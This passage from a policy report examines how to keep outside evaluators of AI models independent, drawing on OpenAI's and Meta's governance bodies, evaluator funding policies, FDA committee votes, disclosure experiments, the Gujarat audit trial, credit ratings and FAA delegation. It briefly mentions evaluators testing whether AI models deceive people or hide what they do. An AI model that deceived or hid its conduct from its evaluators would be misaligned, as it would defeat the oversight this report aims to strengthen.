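The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. This type of company can weigh a public mission against profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, and both attached conditions before they let it proceed:

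- The committee belongs to the non-profit and can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release.
- On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the business, but can observe its board meetings and see its information.
- Within a year, the non-profit had to have at least two directors who weren't also directors of the business.

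The power to stop a release is much more direct than any power Anthropic's trust has. If the trust disagrees with a release, it can replace directors over the following weeks, but the model may already be public by then.

The committee's membership is a weaker point, because its other three members were also directors of the business at the time of the restructuring. They might approve a sales plan that relied on a new model and then have to decide whether to delay that model. The rule about the chair removes this overlap for one of the four members. The fourth condition required little more, since the chair already counted as one of the two separate directors.

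The non-profit has its own financial interest, since after the restructuring it owned about 26% of the business, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. This resembles the University of Pennsylvania's position in the Gelsinger case, but with far more money involved. The foundation plans to fund its charitable work from this stake, so even a director with no OpenAI shares might worry that a long delay would leave less money for that work. The duty to consider only the mission is meant to address this, but an outsider would find it hard to prove why a director voted a certain way.

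State officials can enforce the conditions, which makes them stronger than the promises in the White House accord. But the conditions barely cover individual directors' shares or past jobs.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison because Meta tried to make the board's funding and membership independent of the company. The board doesn't test AI models or approve their release, so it is a better example of how to set up an independent body than of how to check a model.

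Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Because Meta paid in advance, it can't respond to an unwelcome decision by cutting the board's budget the next month, although this protection weakens as the money runs out.

Meta chose the board's first co-chairs, who worked with the company to select other early members. A committee of the board then took over the search for new members, whom the trustees formally appoint. Members can serve at most three terms of three years each. The influence of Meta's first choices should therefore fade as the early members leave, although they help choose their replacements.

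The board's charter also bars members from having actual or perceived conflicts of interest that could compromise their judgment, so the board has rules for both individual members and the organisation. A similar body for AI safety would need a larger and more reliable budget, because testing a new model takes more staff and computing power than reviewing a post. It would also need a right to access unreleased models.

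### Google's proposal for an industry regulator

Google has proposed that the AI industry set up a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. It gets much of its income from its members' fees, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve most of its rules.

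The independence of such a body would depend largely on who sat on its board. FINRA's rules require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it. If an AI version left out this requirement, the largest developers could control the organisation that writes their auditors' standards.

An outside majority might not be enough to protect an AI version of FINRA from pressure by its funders. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, few of which could threaten its budget alone, but an AI version would rely on a handful of large developers, as a pooled fund would. FINRA's members also can't easily leave, because most US firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to it. Developers could leave a voluntary AI version more easily.

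The board would also need rules for individual reviewers, because a retired AI executive with a large shareholding could otherwise take one of the seats meant for the public. It would also matter who picked the public members, since the companies could fill the required number of seats with people they expected to be sympathetic.

### What the evaluators do about money

Outside evaluators differ on whether to accept money from AI companies. METR took no payment from OpenAI when it reviewed an incident at the company in 2026, so OpenAI had no fee to withhold if it disliked the findings. METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but it still depends on those companies for access.

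Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people or hide what they are doing, argues that evaluators should receive fair payment under a written conflict-of-interest policy. One advantage is that the company creating the risk pays to have it checked. Another is that evaluators don't have to rely on donors, as they would if reviews were free. Donors may have their own interests and may not want to pay for every company's audits.

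The value of a written policy depends on its terms. Publishing the policy and the share of income from each client would let outsiders judge how serious any dependence on fees was.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded, works on standards for AI audits. It takes a position between the other two and limits funding from AI companies and their staff.

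The limits on staff matter because employees of AI companies often own shares in them. If 50 employees of X each gave an evaluator $100,000, the evaluator would receive $5 million without any payment from X. Those donations would be less dangerous than a contract with X because no manager there could cancel them. But the evaluator would know that the donors would lose money if a harsh report lowered X's share price.

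Anthropic's share offering may make this problem more common. Its employees have pledged shares to charity and receive special voting shares roughly in proportion to their pledges, according to thezvi. Some of those donations could go to organisations that study AI safety, including ones that evaluate Anthropic. METR's refusal is simple to apply, but it turns away donors who may care about safety and want nothing in return.

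Government evaluators don't face these choices about fees and donations, but they can still depend on the companies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The article argues that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but aren't independent of industry influence. That seems a reasonable description of the risk, because a developer could decline to renew its agreement.

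AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. It could serve the same purpose as the standard terms that Brundage and colleagues propose, but a company could still hire an evaluator that didn't follow it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, where they could watch its work as it happens. According to thezvi, it will do this without waiting for its competitors, although it thinks other measures to slow AI development have to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic has also said it would prefer that a pooled fund or the government eventually pay for such work.

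The order of those steps matters because embedded evaluators depend on the company for their desks, their computer accounts and much of what they learn. If the company also pays them, it controls nearly everything they need to do the job. Pooled funding would end the direct payment but not the other forms of dependence. Anthropic could reduce the risk now by promising in writing not to end an evaluator's access because of a finding, and by letting someone else choose the evaluators.

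| Arrangement | Rules for individuals | Rules for the organisation | Main remaining tie to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Independent auditor and board committee, with neither term defined | The company chooses and pays the auditor |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees must be financially disinterested | Trustees choose their successors and elect three directors outright | Founders can block the seventh director; shareholders can change the trust |
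| OpenAI's committee | The chair can't be a director of the business | Belongs to the non-profit; can halt a release | Other members may also be directors of the business; the non-profit owns part of it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No conflicts that could compromise judgment | Money held in trust; protection from removal over decisions | Meta decides whether to refill the trust |
| Google's proposed regulator | Depends on its rules for board members | Industry body modelled on FINRA | Depends on who controls its board and budget |
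| METR | – | No payment for the OpenAI review; no gifts from leading companies' employees | Access and usage credits |
| Apollo Research | Written conflict policy | Accepts fair payment | Fees and access |
| AVERI | – | Limits on money from AI companies and their staff | Whatever money the limits allow |

### The OpenAI dismissals

Every arrangement in the table covers either reviewers or the organisations they work for. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in autumn 2026 raised a different problem, because evaluators also rely on what the audited company's staff tell them.

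OpenAI says it dismissed the three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, while two of them say they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a confidentiality rule by sharing something an evaluator needed, and the company and the employee could then disagree in good faith about whether the dismissal was for breaking the rule or for helping the evaluator.

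One of the two described a fear of speaking among former colleagues. That fear could weaken even a review by people with no conflicts. Suppose an engineer at X knows that a test left out a model's worst behaviour but is afraid to say so. The evaluator may have no financial ties to X, and everyone on its team may have sold their shares, but it could still approve the model because nobody told it what was missing.

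A company could reduce that fear by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on what employees may discuss. It could name a secure channel for sensitive details and promise not to punish anyone who used it in good faith. OpenAI could still protect information that could help an attacker or a competitor, and employees would know before speaking whether a conversation was allowed. An outside body would have to hear complaints, because otherwise the company would decide whether it had kept its own promise.

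## Does screening individuals make judgments less biased?

Researchers have tested whether screening individuals reduces bias in drug approval and credit rating, where they can compare a person's interests with that person's judgments. Some ties are associated with more favourable judgments, but removing people with conflicts from a large committee rarely changes its decision. Disclosure helps mainly when people can still avoid the conflict.

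### How conflicted experts vote on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside scientists for advice on some new drugs. It follows their advice in most cases, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. An official reads out the members' financial conflicts at the start of each meeting, and transcripts record the votes, so researchers can compare members' conflicts with how they voted.

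*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict, yet members had to withdraw in only about 1% of cases. Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific product. At 23 of those, the vote was split and at least one voter had a conflict, so the researchers could compare conflicted and unconflicted members at the same meeting. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug.

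That result came from members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor (the drug's maker), even though these members would normally gain if the drug failed. Members with ties to the sponsor seemed less likely to support the drug, but only 11 meetings were usable for that comparison, so the estimate means little. The FDA then paid for a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which added vaccines, medical devices and later years, for a total of 172 meetings. The pattern was the same, but weaker and mostly not statistically significant.

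The FDA took the competitor result as evidence that money doesn't bias votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any company in the industry may be a sign that a reviewer favours the industry in general. Either way, the drug studies give little support to the worry that a reviewer with shares in one company will be too harsh on its rival. That worry may still be reasonable in AI, where so few companies compete.

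*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It also separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. Ackerley and colleagues had counted members with both kinds of ties under sponsor ties and again under competitor ties.

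| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues: relative likelihood of voting for the product | Ackerley and colleagues: the same measure | Pham-Kanter: odds of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, with or without other ties | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) | – |
| Competitor, with or without other ties | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) | – |
| Sponsor only | – | – | 1.49 (p = 0.03) |
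| Sponsor and competitors | – | – | 1.16 (p = 0.48) |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | – | – | 4.97 (p = 0.005) |

In the table, 1 means no difference from members without ties, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Pham-Kanter's figures are ratios of odds, which look larger than ratios of probabilities. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60% chance, and one who sat on the sponsor's advisory board would have an 83% chance.

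*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) found that members who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties. It makes sense that having several ties would affect members differently from having one, because someone who advises only the sponsor has a reason to want one result, while someone who advises four rival companies has less reason to favour any of them. Pham-Kanter also thought that members with several ties might have more expertise or be more sceptical, according to Relias Media.

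This doesn't prove that the money caused the votes. A company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already like its products. In that case, the tie would still help an oversight body spot a lenient reviewer, but making the reviewer resign from the board wouldn't change their opinion. Recusal would therefore work better than ending the tie.

The result also depends on which ties researchers count. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition. With a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Expertise and other personal characteristics explained votes better than conflicts did.

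The drug studies support the claim that some ties predict judgments, particularly close ties to a single company, but they don't justify excluding whoever has the most ties. An AI expert with small consulting contracts at five developers would look worse on a disclosure form than one whose only tie is a seat on one developer's advisory board, but the second is probably the riskier choice to review that developer.

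Screening can also overlook people who aren't scientific experts. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) say in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives on its committees who have ties to groups funded by drug companies. An AI panel with seats for charities or consumer groups could easily make the same mistake.

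### Would excluding them change the decision?

Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest, and no result changed. Ackerley and colleagues did the same for 139 meetings at which someone had a conflict, and seven results changed. Of those seven, four became ties and two went from ties to decisions, one in each direction.

The recount changed only one result from approval to rejection. In 2007 a committee had voted 9 to 6 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for children aged 12 to 59 months with no history of wheezing. Since the recount reversed that vote, at least four of the nine supporters must have had conflicts.

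The recounts usually made the margin less favourable to the product, but much of this shift would occur even without bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and two members have conflicts, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 10 even though everyone agreed. When Ackerley and colleagues left out unanimous votes, removing members with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

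In a much more worrying case, a committee considered three painkillers with known risks in 2005. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Exclusion can clearly matter, then, when many members have ties and the others are closely divided. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting, but their results don't include it because it took place after their study period and the FDA didn't class it as a product meeting.

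The recounts also can't show that screening is useless, because the FDA had already barred people with the most serious conflicts and the recounts cover only those it tolerated. They also leave everyone else's votes unchanged, although a persuasive member with a conflict might have won over colleagues. Lurie and colleagues looked for signs of this influence and found no relationship between the share of conflicted members at a meeting and its result, but they had data on only 76 meetings.

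Someone else usually takes the excluded member's seat and votes instead. Cooper and Golec found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, votes for approval rose and the members' average expertise fell sharply. Supporters of exclusion would expect approval votes to fall. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, estimated bias and skill separately for each adviser. They found that advisers with industry ties were more skilled and more likely to support a drug, but that removing the ties would have had only a small effect on votes.

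Excluding conflicted members seems to change few decisions on large committees that have already screened out the most serious conflicts. Conflicts matter more in small groups, such as the three-person groups that can draft opinions for the EU's 60-member panel. Suppose a conflict of interest raises one reviewer's chance of voting favourably from 50% to 60%, while everyone else votes independently with even odds. The chance of a favourable majority rises by about 2 percentage points on a panel of 13, roughly the average size of the FDA committees. It rises by 5 points on a panel of three and by 10 points if the reviewer decides alone.

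### When disclosure backfires and when it works

Disclosure relies on other people to adjust for the conflicted person's bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people can do that. They had 146 students estimate the value of coins in six jars, according to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*.

Some students acted as advisers. They examined each jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* describes a version of the experiment in which a note on the advice told the estimator about this conflict.

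Conflicted advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers earned more with disclosure than without it, and estimators earned less.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In a follow-up study, people judged biased advice to be less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict.

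Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In one experiment, conflicted advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws. Of the people who got this advice, 52% followed it when the adviser kept the conflict secret and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Those who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about refusing it because refusing might look like an accusation. The effect was much weaker when people learned of the conflict privately from someone else. This is a reason for AI oversight bodies to publish reviewers' interests in a register instead of having reviewers announce them in person to the officials they advise.

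Advisers could not avoid the conflict in any of these experiments, but they could in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014). Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and were told how many were filled in. Each then advised a partner who could see only nine of the dots and had to estimate how many were filled in across the whole grid.

In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the partner's estimate was too high. Disclosure again made the advice more biased. On average, it was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 with it. In the second experiment, 101 advisers could choose between payment for an accurate estimate and a larger, conflicted payment for a high one. When the choice was secret, 63% took the conflicted payment, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. The average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 with it. In a third experiment,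 with 248 university alumni, 39% took the conflicted payment when the choice was secret and 16% when they had to disclose it.

In the third experiment, disclosure improved the average advice because fewer advisers chose to have a conflict. It didn't make the remaining conflicted advisers more honest. Their advice was about 145 dots too high whether or not they had to disclose the conflict.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In 2002 the FDA began to require committee members to disclose more details about their conflicts at product meetings. Members complied almost completely, but Lurie and colleagues found little effect on how many had conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein point to a more hopeful case, in which drug companies spent less on marketing, including gifts to doctors, after the District of Columbia made them disclose that spending. Sah and Loewenstein couldn't tell whether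 the doctors or the companies had changed their behaviour.

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. This is a good reason not to expect the public to correct for bias in an AI audit, since outsiders usually can't check the evidence. Their objection matters less for Sah and Loewenstein's main result, which depends on advisers avoiding the conflict rather than on anyone catching a lie.

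Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that competition among advisers for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. But the clients they discuss are the people who rely on the advice. When an AI developer hires its own auditor, the client is the company under review, so competition among auditors could reward leniency.

The timing of disclosure therefore matters for AI reviewers. If an evaluator told its staff in January that it would publish their shareholdings in June, they would have time to sell. Listing the shares in a finished audit report, as section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act would allow, is too late to prevent conflicts during that audit, unless the auditors expected the disclosure and sold in advance. Disclosure also does little about ties that people can't end. For example, staff at the invented evaluator that gets 60% of its income from X can't avoid that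 conflict without changing jobs.

A disclosure threshold may also encourage people to stay just below it. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, notes that people may go out of their way to avoid the technical conditions for disclosure, even at some loss to themselves. For example, a candidate for the EU panel could sell just enough shares to get under its €10,000 limit and still have most of the conflict of interest.

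### Future jobs and cooling-off periods

Besides holding shares or receiving fees, a reviewer may hope for a job with the company under review. Credit analysts face the same temptation, since they often go to work for companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings. The researchers found no evidence that they did the same for the other companies they covered, which makes general leniency an unlikely explanation.

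Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, similarly found that analysts who advise investors on shares issued biased profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations for a company in the year before they joined it.

Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, found that the hope of a job can also improve an analyst's work. The study followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings of complex securities between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy using corrections that a separate team at Moody's later made to the ratings.

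An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 5.5 percentage points, or 78%, more likely to get a job at one of these banks. This may only show that banks hire talented people, so Kempf also measured how accuracy changed when the chance of a bank job changed for reasons outside the analyst's control, such as a sudden rise in hiring. When that chance rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

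But Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Being generous to a particular bank made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, though being generous to banks in general didn't help an analyst get a job. The two studies therefore agree more than they first seem to. The prospect of a job in the industry can make analysts work harder, but it can also make them favour a particular company if they might work there.

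Kempf concludes that banning analysts from joining companies they have recently rated would probably reduce their effort less than banning them from joining any bank. For AI, that favours barring evaluators from joining a developer for a year after reviewing it, while leaving other developers free to hire them. California's legislature dropped a 12-month wait of this kind from AB 1405.

The narrow version could still become a broad ban in practice, because there are few leading developers. An evaluator who within a year tested models from all six companies in the White House accord would have to avoid them all. Limiting the waiting period to people who led the review or wrote its conclusions would reduce the problem.

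Another option is to recheck a person's work after they leave. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, requires rating agencies to review some ratings by analysts who move to companies they rated, as Kempf notes in an earlier draft. An AI oversight body could have someone else re-examine a departing reviewer's last year of reports on their new employer. People would still be free to change jobs, but the re-examination would work only if the body had kept the test results and still had access to the model.

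These studies all concern people who leave an organisation that checks companies to join a company they checked. They don't test rules for moves in the other direction, which make a developer's former employees wait before they can review it. Such rules may still be sensible, but they are supported by general reasoning about loyalty and the awkwardness of judging one's own past work.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

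Drug committee members vote on evidence that other people have collected, mostly from clinical trials. AI evaluators often design the tests, decide how hard to push the model and choose which results to report. This gives them more discretion than committee members have, and the Institute of Medicine treats greater discretion as a reason to expect more undue influence. A tie that slightly changes a vote on a drug could have a larger effect on an AI evaluation, for example by leading the evaluator to stop testing a day early.

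Mistakes are also harder to detect in AI evaluation than in credit ratings. Moody's corrected its analysts' mistakes, and investors eventually lost money on bad securities, but a dangerous capability that an evaluator misses may go unnoticed for years. A developer could therefore reward an evaluator's technical skill without knowing whether their past findings were correct, so the improvement in accuracy that Kempf found might be smaller in AI.

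The results of the disclosure experiments probably apply best to AI oversight, because they concern general reactions to a conflict and don't depend on knowledge of drugs or bonds. But the participants were advising strangers for a few dollars, whereas an AI evaluator may have shares worth more than a year's pay and a professional reputation to lose.

None of these studies covered AI safety reviewers. A comparable study would need records of each reviewer's interests and of the judgment each reviewer made before the group agreed on a report. The EU panel already publishes its members' declarations of interests, which would provide the first of these. An oversight body could collect the second by asking reviewers to record a private rating of a model's risk before they discuss it.

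Researchers could also test for bias without waiting for years of real audits, by giving reviewers the same test results and randomly varying the company name on them. If reviewers who held shares in a company rated the results as safer when they carried that company's name, and reviewers without shares didn't, that would be direct evidence of bias.

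## Does changing who pays and appoints change what reviewers report?

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported far more truthfully when the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them. This finding, from a two-year randomised trial in a working audit market, is the best evidence for institution-level rules. A study of credit ratings found a smaller effect in the same direction. The evidence from aircraft certification and medical ethics boards is less conclusive, because nobody has compared the quality of reviews under different arrangements.

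### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

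The old scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But officials thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Among factories that reported what they paid, the average was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings.

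The trial covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, most of them in textiles. The researchers left 240 under the old arrangement and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
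- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old arrangement. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings from the same outlets.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

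| Measure | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

The new arrangement therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It didn't end them, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the particle limit than the colleges did.

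Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new arrangement than at their other factories, so the new arrangement didn't work only by attracting more honest firms. This is a problem for the view that screening individuals is enough, because a firm that passed a test of character or shareholdings would have passed it for both sets of factories. However, a firm might have sent different staff to each set. Among only the readings that the colleges had repeated, the difference within firms was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

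The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old arrangement, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

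The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them stayed above the limits. These factories probably cut the most because they faced the harshest penalties. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected severe punishment.

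### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced the parts together because the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the trial can't show that central payment alone made auditors more honest. The auditors' fee also nearly doubled, which gave them more to lose if the regulator banned them.

Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on each other. Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't by itself stop factories from choosing lenient ones. If the fund also assigned the auditors but nobody repeated their readings, an auditor could keep the fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe from the factory.

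The study contains two pieces of evidence about the separate effects, though neither comes from random assignment. The first is a change in reported pollution when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy. At factories under the new arrangement, reported pollution had been falling during the first year but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Factories under the old arrangement showed no such jump. Auditors under the new arrangement had probably still been leaving out some bad readings until accuracy affected their pay.

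The second clue comes from repeat checks that the colleges began late in the trial at some factories that still chose and paid their own auditors. Audit firms that had recently been rechecked then reported more accurately at such factories. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that rechecking can help even when the auditee still pays. If so, the FRONTIER Act's power to order a second assessment could be worth having even without a change in who pays the first evaluator.

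Two years may also be too short to show how people adapt. Duflo and colleagues point out that the colleges could eventually collude with the auditors they check. An AI scheme that relied on one organisation to recheck all the others would have the same weakness.

### How India used the results

Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the trial. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither factories nor officials can choose them, and academic experts recheck their work. But factories pay for the audits at a fixed price, according to J-PAL. Gujarat evidently decided that it mattered more to stop factories from choosing auditors and bargaining over fees than to stop them from paying. That may be right, but the trial paid auditors from a central fund, so it doesn't show that the cheaper version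 works equally well.

In August 2025 the national government issued Environment Audit Rules, which combine both levels of rule (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Auditors can't be relatives, employees or business partners of the people they audit, have a financial interest in the project, or review reports they wrote themselves. One rule requires auditors to be assigned at random, but another describes audits that the project's own developer assigns.

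The ministry left fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid, although the Gujarat trial was about those conflicts. It also reports that almost half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. A board without enough staff may fail to act on an honest report, and factories would then have little reason to clean up.

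### When a rating agency changed its customers

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings until 1974, when it also began charging issuers. During those four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds but were paid by different customers.

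Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this history to test whether the payer affects the rating. They compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After the switch, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A general improvement in the economy can't easily explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

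The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. In their 2011 summary of the study, the researchers estimate that this saved the typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the fees were likely to be higher or because the issuer had weaker credit and needed a higher rating more. This is the most convincing part of the study, because a general change in S&P's methods in 1974 would probably have raised ratings on other bonds as well.

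The researchers had no independent check on the ratings like the one the Gujarat colleges provided on audits. They show that S&P became more generous, but a comparison with Moody's can't establish which agency was right. S&P might have been too strict before 1974. The switch also wasn't random, and S&P could have changed other things at the same time.

Charging investors doesn't guarantee honest ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they too want inflated ratings, which let them hold risky, high-yield bonds with less capital.

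An AI evaluator paid by the businesses that use a model could face similar pressure. Suppose a regulator lets banks use only AI systems that have passed a safety audit. A bank that wants to use the newest model would prefer that it pass, even though the model's failures could harm the bank. A government should therefore ask which result the new payer would prefer before changing who pays.

Ownership may matter as well as fees. Two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which the two had important stakes more favourably than S&P did. The gap grew with the size and length of the investment. A check of Moody's analysts' personal shareholdings could have missed this tie, because the stakes belonged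 to the agency's owners. An evaluator whose main investor also owns part of an AI developer would need an ownership rule for the same reason.

### Aircraft engineers who approve their employer's designs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its safety approvals. Under the older system, the manufacturer paid these engineers, but the FAA appointed each one and they answered to the FAA for that work.

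In 2005 the FAA expanded a system that authorises organisations instead. A manufacturer with an authorisation runs a unit of its own staff, who make safety findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009 and could then largely choose the unit's members. The law requires the members to act independently of Boeing when they do this work, but Boeing employs them, and their colleagues design the aircraft they approve.

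Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and led Congress to add protections for individual members of the units while keeping the units themselves. Since January 2022, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code has required the FAA to approve each new member of an aircraft design unit, a decision it can't delegate to the manufacturer. The FAA has 30 days to decide and can withdraw its approval at any time. Congress also made it unlawful for supervisors at makers of large aircraft to interfere with members' work, with a fine for each violation.

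This addresses an institutional problem by regulating individual reviewers. The law's listed qualifications cover skill, knowledge, character and past violations, but not financial interests. A rule against financial ties to the manufacturer would make little sense, because the manufacturer or one of its contractors or suppliers pays the members' salaries.

An expert panel requested by Congress examined how well the system was working at Boeing, conducting more than 250 interviews. Its conclusions were published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Boeing had moved the unit's management away from its design engineers, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish the unit's members through their pay and their ranking for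 temporary layoffs. Some members said their bosses had treated them differently or moved them to other work after they raised concerns.

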